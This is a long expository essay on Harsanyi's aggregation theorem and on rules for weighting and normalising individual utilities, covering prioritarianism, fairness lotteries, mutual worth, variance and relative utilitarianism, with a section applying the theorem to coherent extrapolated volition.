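A group that maximises the expected value of f₁(u₁) + f₂(u₂) satisfies the vNM axioms. If it also respects unanimity, Harsanyi's theorem implies that this sum must equal a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b. If one person's utility can vary while the other's stays fixed, f₁ and f₂ must then both be straight lines, so transforming either utility non-linearly violates unanimity.

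A non-linear transformation can leave the ranking of gambles unchanged when there are few outcomes. For Ann and Carl, adding the square roots of their utilities gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 1.57 and Cardiff 1. These scores equal 2.29 times the ordinary sums, minus 1.29, so both methods rank every gamble over the three cities the same way. This changes if Ann and Carl can also stay at home, which has a utility of 0 for both. A coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff is worth 0.5 to each of them. A gamble with a 65% chance of Bangkok and a 35% chance of staying at home is worth about 0.49 to Ann and 0.33 to Carl, so both prefer the coin flip. But the sum of square roots ranks the other gamble higher, giving it 1.02 and the coin flip 1.

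How serious such violations are depends on how sharply the function curves. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a group that respects unanimity only approximately. Whenever all members like x at least as much as y, the group's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. This holds if and only if some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with non-negative weights and a constant added, stays within ε/2 of the group's utility everywhere. When the utilities are continuous and the set of gambles is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), the distance from the group's utility to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

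If the colleagues' utilities can be any two numbers between 0 and 1, the square-root rule's largest violation comes from comparing a sure 0.25 each with a 25% chance of 1 each and otherwise 0. Both colleagues are indifferent, but the group scores the sure plan at 1 and the gamble at 0.5. So ε is 0.5, and the nearest weighted sum, u₁ + u₂ + 0.25, is never more than 0.25 away from the group's score. A violation of 0.5 is large on a scale that runs from 0 to 2. Raising each utility to the power 0.9 instead of taking its square root reduces the largest violation to about 0.08. A prioritarian who wants only a mild bias towards the worse-off can therefore keep violations of unanimity small. But Nascimento requires the group to satisfy the vNM axioms, so the result doesn't cover groups that give up independence instead.

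### Square roots of expected utilities

Suppose the group works out each colleague's expected utility first and then adds the square roots. If every colleague's expected utility rises, so does the score, so the rule respects unanimous preferences. The risky plan now scores √0.5 + √0.5, about 1.41, and beats the safe plan's 1.26.

Suppose one plan gives the colleagues utilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each plan scores 1. A coin flip between them gives each colleague an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores 1.41, and the group prefers the coin flip to either of its possible results. This violates independence, which implies that if the group is indifferent between the two plans, replacing one with the other in half of a mixture should make no difference. A coin flip between the two plans should therefore be as good as a coin flip between the first plan and itself, which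 is just the first plan.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) defended the preference for the coin. If two people have equal claims to something they can't share, a coin flip gives both a fair chance, while handing it to either outright gives the other no chance. Diamond accepted independence for individuals, who may care only about what they end up with, but thought a society may also care about how it reaches its decisions.

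Harsanyi replied that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from his paper's original subtitle. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) argued that the postulates behind expected utility are inescapable for policy decisions. This argument alone doesn't answer Diamond, because the dispute is about whether those postulates bind a society.

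A more specific objection to Diamond concerns what happens after the coin lands. If the first colleague wins, the group can give them the prize, which scores 1, or flip again, which scores 1.41. By its own rule, the group should flip again, and keep flipping for ever. Diamond's defenders can answer that the loser has already had a fair chance, so winning after a coin flip is a different outcome from getting the prize by decree. That is reasonable, but if we describe the outcomes this way, preferring the coin no longer violates independence, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to the new outcomes. If the colleagues themselves care about fair procedures, their utilities reflect this and a weighted sum can favour the coin. If neither of them cares, a group that does care will violate Pareto indifference. The remaining disagreement is about whether fairness matters even when nobody affected wants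 it.

### A separate curve for each person

Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, describe the rules that become possible under weaker versions of independence. They use another of Harsanyi's devices, an impartial observer who imagines having a certain chance of being each person in society. If the observer satisfies independence in full, they maximise the sum of zᵢUᵢ, where zᵢ is the chance of being person i and Uᵢ is that person's expected utility. An earlier paper by the same group required independence only when the observer mixes chances of being different people while the gamble over outcomes stays the same. With a further condition that preferences be varied enough, the observer then maximises the sum of

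zᵢφᵢ(Uᵢ),

where each φᵢ is an increasing function that may be curved and may differ from person to person. If the observer has an equal chance of being either colleague and both functions are square roots, this ranks plans as the sum of square roots of expected utilities does. It can therefore accommodate Diamond's view, and separate functions also let the observer allow for people's different attitudes to risk. The price is that a person's marginal weight now depends on their prospects as well as on who they are.

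The economist Marc Fleurbaey objected that such rules account for inequality in people's chances but not in their results. They treat a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equal to 0.5 each for certain, although the coin flip is sure to leave one person with nothing. He proposed replacing each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then taking the expected value. With square roots, the equivalent of (1, 0) is 0.25, because √0.25 is the average of √1 and √0. The table compares this rule with the others.

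| Plan | Plain sum | Roots of outcome utilities | Roots of expected utilities | Expected equivalent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 each for certain | 0.8 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.4 |
| Coin flip: both get 1 or both get 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Coin flip: one gets 1, the other 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.25 |

Fleurbaey's rule matches the colleagues' preference for the coin flip on which they win or lose together. They like the coin flip that only one of them can win just as much, since it also gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, but the rule scores it below a sure 0.4 each. Because the rule satisfies independence, Harsanyi's theorem implies that it must violate unanimity in some cases, which Fleurbaey accepts. He and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue that we should decide as we would with full information, and anyone who knew how the coin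 would land would know that one colleague was about to get nothing. This seems a better reason for overruling a unanimous group than any we could give for using the plain sum of square roots, because it applies only when the results are unequal.

Grant and colleagues show that, with three or more people and mild conditions on the variety of their preferences, only utilitarian rules belong to both of these families. Under these conditions, no rule in both families can transform utilities non-linearly before adding them.

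### Why use vNM utilities at all?

Harsanyi believed his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen and Weymark disagreed, for two reasons that Fleurbaey and Mongin distinguish.

Sen objected that vNM utilities predict choices between gambles but may not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which each person's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. One outcome gives two people 5 units of well-being each, and another gives them 10 and 0. The totals are equal, but the sums of utilities are 4.47 and 3.16, so the group that Harsanyi describes, which maximises the sum of vNM utilities, prefers the equal outcome. It is therefore prioritarian about well-being. A prioritarian can use this to avoid the violations of unanimity described above, but only by claiming that people are, or should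 be, cautious about their own well-being to exactly the degree that the group favours the worse-off.

Weymark objected that the sum is an artefact of notation. If we describe each member by the square of their expected utility, the group's score becomes a sum of square roots, although nobody's preferences have changed. On this view, we learn nothing about a group from whether its formula is linear or non-linear.

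Weymark is right about the formula, but adding utilities and adding transformed utilities can still lead a group to different choices. A group that maximises the sum of its members' expected utilities is indifferent between (1, 0), (0, 1) and a coin flip between them. A group that adds up the square roots of expected utilities prefers the coin flip. Rewriting the score in different notation changes neither group's preferences. Harsanyi's premises are about preferences between gambles, and his conclusion can be stated as a restriction on which gambles the group may choose. The vNM representation is special because it is the one in which mixing gambles means averaging their utilities. This answers Weymark if we want to know what a group will choose, but it leaves open Sen's question of whether the choice is good.

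Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to any exact quantity that vNM utility could differ from. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, surface area or volume. She says Harsanyi chose one way of making the quantity precise and then asked whether utilitarianism was true of it.

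Her defence is weaker if there is another good way to measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several candidates. We could count just-noticeable differences in pleasure, but then the same pay rise would do more good to a person who notices smaller differences. We could ask how many years in one state are worth a year in another, but this assumes that extra years never have diminishing value. Each method makes a questionable assumption, so Greaves's diagnosis is plausible. But someone who trusts one of these measures can still ask whether people should be risk-neutral about well-being measured that way, and they can't use the aggregation theorem to answer that question.

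Fleurbaey and Mongin take up Sen's challenge directly. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total well-being, w₁ + w₂ for two people. A person's well-being has to put certain outcomes in the same order as their vNM utility, but either could be a curved function of the other. Fleurbaey and Mongin then assume that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to gambles while satisfying the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's vNM utility is a weighted sum of the two people's vNM utilities. It must also rise with total well-being, so there are increasing functions such that

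f(w₁ + w₂) = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂).

If a fixed amount of well-being moves from the first person to the second, the total stays the same, so the fall in f₁ must equal the rise in f₂. The fall depends only on the first person's starting level and the rise only on the second's, so they can be equal for all starting levels only if neither depends on the starting level. Given continuity, f₁ and f₂ are straight lines with the same slope, and well-being is itself a vNM utility. Anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, utilitarian or not, must therefore maximise a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal.

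The argument depends on the assumption that the utilitarian ranking extends to gambles. If people's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being, no such extension exists, and a utilitarian must give up either total well-being or one of Harsanyi's conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that any utilitarian theorist would reject the assumption as irrelevant, but they accept that someone might reject the vNM axioms or the Pareto principle themselves.

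Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, considers utility functions that measure the strength of improvements, so that a larger gap in utility means a larger improvement. In a theorem parallel to Harsanyi's, the group's function is a weighted sum of these utilities. If the axioms of both theorems hold, each person's strength-of-improvement utility must coincide with their vNM utility. Hosoya finds this paradoxical because the two concepts seem unrelated, and concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but denies that it gives a compelling moral reason to treat vNM utility as cardinal.

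### Coherent extrapolated volition

Mennen's post applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Mennen assumes that each person and the AI satisfy the vNM axioms, that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, and that there is at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way. The AI must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Mennen urges readers not to add a term for equality, because individual utilities already include risk aversion, and an AI with the extra term might do something that everyone opposes.

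Some people object to adding utilities because of utility monsters, hypothetical beings who gain so much from resources that a utilitarian would give them everything. Mennen replies that giving the monsters' utilities small enough weights prevents this. But equal weights can be less fair than they look. If an egoist cares only about their own happiness, and an altruist cares about the average of both people's happiness, adding their utilities counts the egoist's happiness one and a half times and the altruist's only half a time.

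One commenter thought that Mennen had defended the wrong premise. The commenter wrote that most rules that depart from a weighted sum respect unanimity but violate the vNM axioms at the group level, which need not be terrible. If six people want one indivisible slice of pie, the fair procedure is to roll a die, although all six results are equally unfair. This is Diamond's argument again. If one of the six likes pie slightly more than the others on the agreed scale, an AI that adds utilities with equal weights will give that person the slice without rolling a die.

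In response, Mennen suggested an argument that doesn't require the group to satisfy the vNM axioms. Suppose outcomes A, B and C give one person utilities of 0, 1 and 4, and another person 4, 1 and 0. The AI will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C, with equal probability. If it always helps whoever would be worse off, it chooses B in either case, and each person gets a utility of 1. If it adds utilities, it chooses A in the first case and C in the second, and each person has an expected utility of 2. Both people would therefore prefer the AI that adds utilities.

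This is a strong argument against applying a curved rule to one choice at a time. Someone who favours the worst-off could instead apply the rule once, to complete plans, and would then also pick A in the first case and C in the second. But the AI would have to stick to the plan. If it reconsidered when offered B and C, it would switch to B because one person would otherwise get 0.

Other comments questioned assumptions that Mennen hadn't stated. The theorem concerns a fixed population with fixed preferences. If the AI counted whoever was alive when it was switched on, people could gain influence by having children who shared their values or by killing people who didn't. Mennen added a note to the post accepting the point. Real people also violate the vNM axioms, and they disagree about probabilities. Mennen answered that extrapolation should make preferences consistent, and that the AI should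 ask what people would want if they shared its better probability estimates. Both answers rely heavily on the extrapolation, which the theorem doesn't describe.

The most difficult objection came from a commenter who saw CEV as a bargain between people who could otherwise fight. Suppose that one agent has a utility of 1 if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise, and that another has the same preference for staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that makes neither of them worse off in expectation can't choose paperclips or staples outright. It has to prefer something like a coin flip between them, but no agent that satisfies the vNM axioms strictly prefers a coin flip to both of its outcomes. If the AI gives the two agents equal weight, it is indifferent between paperclips, staples and the coin flip, and if the weights differ at all, it gives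 everything to the agent with the larger weight.

Another participant suggested flipping the coin first and then building an AI that satisfies the vNM axioms and serves the winner. Each agent has a 50% chance of winning, which is better than fighting. The first commenter agreed that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the two agents have to choose the lottery themselves and the resulting AI doesn't share their joint preference for the lottery.

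## How the shape of a utility function sets its weight after normalisation

Normalising is one way to settle the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. A common rule fixes each agent's zero and unit before the utilities are added, so Ann gains nothing by writing hers as 4u + 1, because the rule undoes the change. The usual rules base the unit on how widely an agent's utilities spread over some set of outcomes, so an agent's weight can depend on its preferences about outcomes that nobody is proposing.

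People who act separately need to use the same weights, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues for agents who want to compromise but cannot communicate. Suppose Ann will give up 2 units of her utility to give Carl 1 unit of his, while Carl will give up only 1 unit to give Ann 1. If Ann makes one fewer such sacrifice, she gains 2 and Carl loses 1. If Carl also makes one fewer, he gains 1 and Ann loses 1. Overall, Ann is 1 unit better off and Carl is no worse off, so their original plans were wasteful.

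### Three ways to set the unit

In the formulas below, u is an agent's original utility function and û is the normalised one. The group chooses the outcome with the highest total û.

- Range normalisation: û = (u − min u) / (max u − min u), so the agent's worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1.
- Variance normalisation: û = (u − mean u) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of u, the square root of its average squared distance from the mean. As Demski notes in *Comparing Utilities*, this requires a probability distribution over the outcomes.
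- Mutual worth: û = (u − u(d)) / (max u − u(d)), where d is the disagreement point, so disagreement gets 0 and the agent's best attainable outcome gets 1.

The subtracted constants don't affect the choice. On the original scale, an agent's marginal weight is 1 divided by the denominator. All three rules give more weight to agents whose utilities vary less over the outcomes the rule uses.

The rules define equal influence differently. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (Armstrong, 2019) suggests asking how much utility an agent would give up for control of the decision. Range normalisation scales utilities so that every agent would give up the same amount to take control from a nemesis who wants to minimise its utility. Mutual worth does the same for moving from the disagreement point to full control. Variance normalisation equalises how much the agents' utilities typically vary across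 the options. It depends on squared utilities, so it doesn't fit the willingness-to-pay interpretation.

Stuart Armstrong proposed mutual worth to take account of power. In *Gains from trade* (2013), a galactic republic meets a slug that owns at most one leaf. Range normalisation would devote a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production to the slug. Mutual worth magnifies the republic's utilities enormously because it can gain only a leaf, while the slug's utilities shrink to almost nothing because it could gain a galaxy of leaves. The formula measures how much an agent still wants, which isn't quite the same as power, so a slug that was content with its leaf and hardly cared about the galaxy would also get a very large weight.

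Ann's utilities for the three cities (0, 0.75 and 1) and Carl's (1, 0.5 and 0) already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation doesn't change them, and the pair choose Bangkok. If the three cities are equally likely, the standard deviations are 0.425 for Ann and 0.408 for Carl, so variance normalisation gives Ann slightly less weight, but Bangkok still wins. Mutual worth normalisation depends on what happens if they disagree. If they would stay at home, which has a utility of 0 for both, the weights are the same as under range normalisation. If they would instead go to Bangkok because they have booked it, Ann can gain at most 0.25 and Carl 0.5. Their weights are the reciprocals of these gains, 4 and 2, and Cardiff ties with Bangkok. If Carl liked Bangkok any less, he would have more to gain and so less weight, and the pair would cancel the booking and go to Cardiff, his least favourite city.

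### Bob's extra nine-tenths of a unit

The best-known objection to mutual worth is a counterexample that Wei Dai posted in a comment on *Gains from trade*. At the disagreement point, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a divisible resource. Alice's utility equals the amount she has. Bob's utility also rises by 1 for the first unit, then rises with a slope of 1/9 until it reaches 1.1 at 1.9 units, and stays flat after that.

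Alice's best outcome, having both units, would raise her utility from 1 to 2, while Bob can gain at most 0.1. Mutual worth therefore leaves Alice's utilities unchanged and multiplies Bob's by ten. If Bob receives an extra amount x, up to 0.9, Alice's normalised utility falls by x and Bob's rises by 10x/9, so the total rises by x/9. Bob gains nothing beyond 1.9 units, so the transfer should stop when he has 1.9 and Alice has 0.1. On the normalised scale, Alice has then lost 0.9 and Bob has gained 1, although his gain was only 0.1 before normalisation.

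The other two rules leave Alice and Bob with one unit each if we normalise over every way of splitting the two units. Alice's utility then ranges from 0 to 2 and Bob's from 0 to 1.1, so range normalisation gives Bob 1.8 times as much weight as Alice. With that weight, Bob's first unit adds 1.8 to the total and his second adds only 0.2, while each unit given to Alice adds 1. If all splits are equally likely, Alice's standard deviation is 0.577 and Bob's is 0.345, so variance normalisation gives Bob 1.7 times Alice's weight. In general, the agents keep one unit each whenever Bob's weight is between 1 and 9 times Alice's. Mutual worth gives him 10 times her weight, which is outside this range.

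The set of outcomes makes more difference than the formula, so these results are not a strong reason to prefer range or variance normalisation to mutual worth. The last two rows of the table show the same calculation using only the splits that give Bob at least the unit he started with.

| Rule | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Ratio | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual worth | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
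| Range, all splits | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance, all splits equally likely | 1.73 | 2.90 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Range, Bob has at least 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Variance, Bob has at least 1, equally likely | 3.46 | 32.0 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

Bob cares a great deal about his first unit. If a rule normalises over a set of splits that includes those in which he loses it, his utilities are widely spread and he gets a modest weight. Normalising over only his possible gains gives him a larger weight, because those gains add little to his utility and the rule scales up that small range.

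Armstrong accepted the calculation but attributed the problem to Bob's low best outcome, which diminishing returns had caused, rather than to diminishing returns themselves. To show that a steep rise in the right place can be just as effective, Armstrong changed Alice's utility so that it jumps to 2 once she has 1.05 units. She can still gain at most 1, so the weights stay the same. But transferring 0.05 units from Bob to Alice now raises her normalised utility by 1 and lowers his by only 0.5, a net gain of 0.5. Giving Bob 1.9 units would add only 0.1, so Alice gets 1.05 units and Bob gets 0.95.

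Armstrong's diagnosis is partly right, because the slope of 1/9 doesn't matter. Dividing by Bob's total gain cancels any positive slope. If his utility rose with a slope of 1 up to 1.9 units, for example, he could gain 0.9, each extra unit would count for 1/0.9, or 1.11, and he would still take 0.9 from Alice. The result depends on Bob reaching his maximum before he has everything. If the slope of 1/9 continued to 2 units, his weight would be exactly 9 and all splits that gave him at least one unit would tie. But reaching a maximum early is a kind of diminishing return. More generally, if most of an agent's gains come from the first part of a transfer and the other agent's utility is linear, mutual worth will usually give the first agent that part.

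### A tiny difference in holdings

In Wei Dai's second case, both agents have linear utility. Suppose Alice has 1.01 units and another agent has 0.99. Alice can gain 0.99 and the other agent 1.01, so Alice's weight is slightly higher and she gets everything. If the other agent had started with 0.02 of Alice's units, she would get nothing.

Another commenter pointed out that Alice might then turn down a gift. If someone offers her 0.01 units on condition that the other agent receives 0.05, both would be richer before they trade. But the other agent would have 1.04 units to Alice's 1.02, and would take all the units. The commenter suggested fixing the disagreement point before anyone makes such an offer.

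Armstrong answered that any rule that adds utilities does this to linear agents. If we plot one agent's utility against the other's, all the splits lie on a straight line, and a weighted sum is highest at one end unless the weights make every point tie. The other two rules support this reply. The agents' utilities have the same range and standard deviation over all splits of two units, so every split ties, and the slightest difference in weight gives everything to one agent. Under mutual worth, by contrast, the richer agent always wins. Wei Dai took the case as a reason to look at rules that don't maximise a weighted sum, such as Nash's bargaining solution. Armstrong, however, saw nothing special about the middle of the line, because the utilities already include any aversion to risk.

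Mutual worth can take everything an agent owns, but Armstrong argues that people who don't know whom they will meet have reason to agree to it, because they should expect to be on the winning side as often as the losing side. If an agent is equally likely to be in either position, its expected normalised utility is half the total, and mutual worth makes the total as large as possible. Wei Dai replied with an agent who is equally likely to meet someone slightly richer or someone with almost nothing. Suppose Alice has 1 unit and the others have 1.01 and 0.01. She loses her whole unit to the first or gains 0.01 from the second, so on average she loses 0.495 units. After normalisation, her loss is 1/1.01, or 0.99, and her gain is 1, so she appears to come out slightly ahead. The normalised average is misleading because a normalised unit is worth about a hundred times more to Alice in the first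 meeting than in the second. Armstrong answered that his argument assumed complete ignorance about possible partners.

*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) contains a theorem that specifies the required ignorance more exactly. The paper studies a version of mutual worth in which nobody can end up worse off than at the disagreement point, so each agent's best outcome is the best that the others would accept. Someone who expects to face many random bargaining problems, and is equally likely to have each role in them, does better on average with this rule than with any other rule that ignores arbitrary units and zeros. The theorem requires the size of a normalised unit to be independent of the shape of the bargaining problem and to have the same average for every role. Alice's two meetings break the first condition, because she wins exactly when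 there is least to gain.

Pivato's version also prevents both of Wei Dai's results. When the agents can only move a fixed resource between them, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so someone would veto every change. Armstrong considered such a restriction and rejected it because it would also stop agents from making large gains that leave others worse off. The restriction still seems worthwhile, since most people wouldn't call it a bargain if one side lost nearly everything.

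### Wanting an odd number of stars

Range normalisation has a different weakness. For example, two agents might share an ice cream, with each agent's utility rising linearly from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. The first agent also wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars, which would add 9 to its utility, but neither agent can affect the number of stars.

Such a strong wish reduces the first agent's influence over the ice cream rather than turning that agent into a utility monster. The first agent's utilities range from 0 to 10, so range normalisation divides them by 10. The whole ice cream is then worth 0.1 to the first agent and 1 to the second, so the second agent gets all of it. The wish about the stars adds the same amount to every option's total, so its only effect is to reduce the weight of the first agent's other preferences.

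One solution is to measure the range only over outcomes the group can bring about. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), Armstrong takes the highest and lowest expected utilities that any available policy would give the agent. If no policy affects the stars, the wish adds the same constant to both, so the agents have equal weights again. But the problem returns if some policy could destroy a star, even if nobody would seriously consider it.

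Another solution is to drop outcomes that everyone would agree to avoid. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) develops a measure of how inefficient an outcome is, and normalises each agent's utility over the Pareto frontier rather than over all the alternatives. Suppose the agents could freely remove a star. Since the second agent doesn't mind, every outcome on the frontier has an odd number of stars. The first agent's utilities there run from 9 to 10, so its range is 1, the same as the second agent's. This fails if a third agent wants an even number, because the frontier then contains outcomes with odd and even numbers of stars.

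A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* wanted to avoid extreme outcomes by giving an extra dollar the same value for every agent. Armstrong objected that this depends on only a small part of the utility function. The commenter then found a worse problem, which arises when an agent's utility is the logarithm of the money spent on its goals. An extra dollar adds a lot of utility when little has been spent, so equalising the dollar's value gives the agent a low weight. The group therefore spends even less on the agent's goals, which lowers the weight further, until the agent gets nothing. The commenter still thought the method was sensible for working out what someone values, but not for dividing resources between rival moral views.

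### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that a good normalisation should give everyone "equal say". They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat each theory as an agent whose weight also depends on how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true. This problem has the same form as combining people's preferences.

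One objection to range normalisation is that it depends only on the utilities of the best and worst options. Suppose there are 100 equally likely options. One agent assigns 0 to half of them and 1 to the other half. Another assigns 0 to one option, 1 to another, and splits the rest evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. Both ranges are 1, so range normalisation leaves these utilities unchanged. When the agents disagree about two options that are neither the second agent's best nor its worst, the first has 1 at stake and the second has 0.02, a ratio of fifty to one. Variance normalisation divides each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the first agent and about 0.071 for the second. This reduces the ratio to about seven to one.

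They illustrate this with Sophie, who has a 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and a 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, a lie is as bad on the first theory as moving from the best to the worst outcome is on the second. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the first theory were only 0.000001%. This is a strong objection, but it relies on including the utilitarian theory's extreme outcomes in the range. If the range covered only Sophie's available options, she should lie.

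In their first formal argument, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues represent a utility function over n options as a point in n-dimensional space. An agent who is indifferent between all the options has no say, and the points for such agents form a straight line. They measure any agent's say by the distance of its point from this line. The nearest point on the line has every coordinate equal to the agent's mean utility, so the straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean. This is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving every agent the same distance gives them all the same variance.

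Different measures of distance give different rules. If the distance between two points is the largest difference between any of their coordinates, the nearest point on the line is halfway between the agent's best and worst utilities, and the distance is half the range. If the distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences, it is proportional to the average distance from the median. This argument alone doesn't settle which rule to use, but it does exclude some, such as making the gap between the average and best options the same for every agent. That rule would give an agent with 99 good options and one terrible one about a hundred times the weight of an agent with the opposite preferences.

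The second argument for equalising variance is based on voting power. If an agent gets a tiny amount of extra influence when nobody knows what the other agents want, the chance that this changes the group's choice between two options is proportional to the difference between the agent's normalised utilities for them. The benefit to the agent if the choice changes is proportional to the same difference, so the expected benefit depends on the average squared difference, which is twice the variance. Equal variance therefore gives every agent the same expected benefit from a little extra influence. If we counted only the chance of changing the choice, we would equalise the average absolute difference instead. This argument seems better than the geometric one because it is about what influence achieves for the agent, and there is a clear reason to count the size of the benefit as well as its probability.

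*Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises the separate problem that variance depends on how we list the options. If we count going to Cardiff by train and by coach as separate options, Ann's weight rises from 0.96 to 1.01 times Carl's, though neither cares how they travel. Their weights under range normalisation would not change.

Irrelevant distinctions between situations can affect the weights more. Suppose a coin determines whether the group will face a decision that only Ann cares about or one that only Carl cares about. A policy specifies a choice for each case, and all policies are equally likely. If Carl's decision will be written in either red or blue ink, a policy must specify a choice for each colour. The two choices partly average out, which halves the variance of Carl's expected utility and raises his weight by 41%. Armstrong considers this failure "a big worry" because the world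 is full of such details.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues address the ink problem in their preferred version by calculating the variance within each decision and averaging it over the decisions that might arise. Splitting one decision into two identical ones then changes nothing, but duplicate options remain a problem unless the probabilities are divided between the copies. They suggest using the probabilities that the decision-maker would have assigned before learning anything about the world. They admit that this is hard to apply, and defend it as a standard for what is right rather than a practical procedure.

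Armstrong later tried to do without probabilities over options. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) sets each agent's zero at the utility it would expect if the group picked a member at random and did whatever that member wanted. The unit is the distance from there to the agent's best outcome. Adding duplicate options, or outcomes that nobody would choose, doesn't change the weights. For Alice and Bob, this method gives Bob 1.7 times Alice's weight, so both keep one unit. But it gives majorities too much influence. If nine agents agree and one has the opposite preferences, the random choice gives each of the nine 90% of what they want. Each then has only 0.1 left to gain and gets a weight of 10, while the tenth gets 1.1. The majority's combined weight is 81 times the dissenter's, instead of nine times.

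### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism rescales each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. The main argument for it is that it follows from axioms that don't mention ranges. Dhillon and Mertens proved in 1999 that it is the only rule that satisfies their axioms, as Brandl (2020) recounts in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*. Brandl extends the result to agents who disagree about probabilities, in which case the group averages their beliefs and adds up their normalised utilities.

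Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a simpler derivation, which Ann and Carl can illustrate. If the only options are Amsterdam and Cardiff, Ann's best city is Carl's worst and vice versa, so swapping the two people has the same effect as swapping the cities' names. A group that favours neither person and ignores the names must therefore be indifferent. Bangkok lies between the best and the worst city for both of them. Peitler and Schlag assume that adding such an option doesn't change how the group ranks the others, so Amsterdam and Cardiff still tie when Bangkok is added. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group maximises a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. Since both utilities run from 0 to 1, the cities tie only if the weights are equal.

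Pivato also derives relative utilitarianism from a principle about dictators. An arbitrator who is indifferent about which bargainer gets the entire benefit of a deal, and who meets certain consistency conditions, will find no other bargaining rule better than relative utilitarianism. Pivato thinks this indifference is reasonable for a neutral arbitrator but not for the bargainers themselves, because people tend to object less to their own dictatorship than to anyone else's.

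These arguments don't determine which outcomes the range should cover. Peitler and Schlag offer two answers, and each gives up part of what Arrow required. Menu-contingent utilitarianism normalises over the currently available options, so the group's ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available. Setting-contingent utilitarianism normalises over everything that could be an option in situations of that kind, so preferences about unavailable outcomes can affect the choice.

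When there are only two options, each person gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so menu-contingent utilitarianism becomes majority voting. Peitler and Schlag describe a choice for five children. The first option gives four of them 1,001 toys each but lets the fifth die of an illness. The second gives those four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. Normalising over the menu favours the first option by 4 to 1. The wider setting also includes possibilities in which each of the other children dies. If normalising over that setting gives death a utility of 0, 1,000 toys 0.999, and both 1,001 toys and the cure 1, the second option wins by 4.996 to 4.

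Majority voting also leads to cycles. If three people rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical method that normalises separately within each decision can produce such cycles, which is one of their reasons for normalising across decisions.

Setting-contingent utilitarianism can change how we judge an ordinary economic policy. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist who would charge students $20 and adults $35 if allowed to, and everyone $30 otherwise. Economists usually compare such policies by total consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. A single price raises the total from $71,250 to $82,500. But if we divide each group's surplus by the most it could get, at a price equal to the production cost of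 zero, the single price lowers the students' figure from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, relative utilitarianism favours charging them different prices. If fewer than about 29% are students, it favours the single price. The adults could in principle compensate the students for the higher price, but this rarely happens, and Peitler and Schlag regard the lower weight on the adults' surplus as a way to account for that.

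Peitler and Schlag recommend setting-contingent utilitarianism for public policy and menu-contingent utilitarianism for bargaining. In bargaining, the menu contains only outcomes that nobody would veto, so their rule is the same as Pivato's. In one of their examples, two people who start with nothing divide one unit of a resource. The first has linear utility, and the second has diminishing returns, with utility a^(2/5) for an amount a. Total utility, 1 − a + a^(2/5), is highest when the second person gets about 22% of the resource. That share depends on the curvature of that person's utility function. It would be 25% with √a and only 8% with the more sharply curved a^(1/10).

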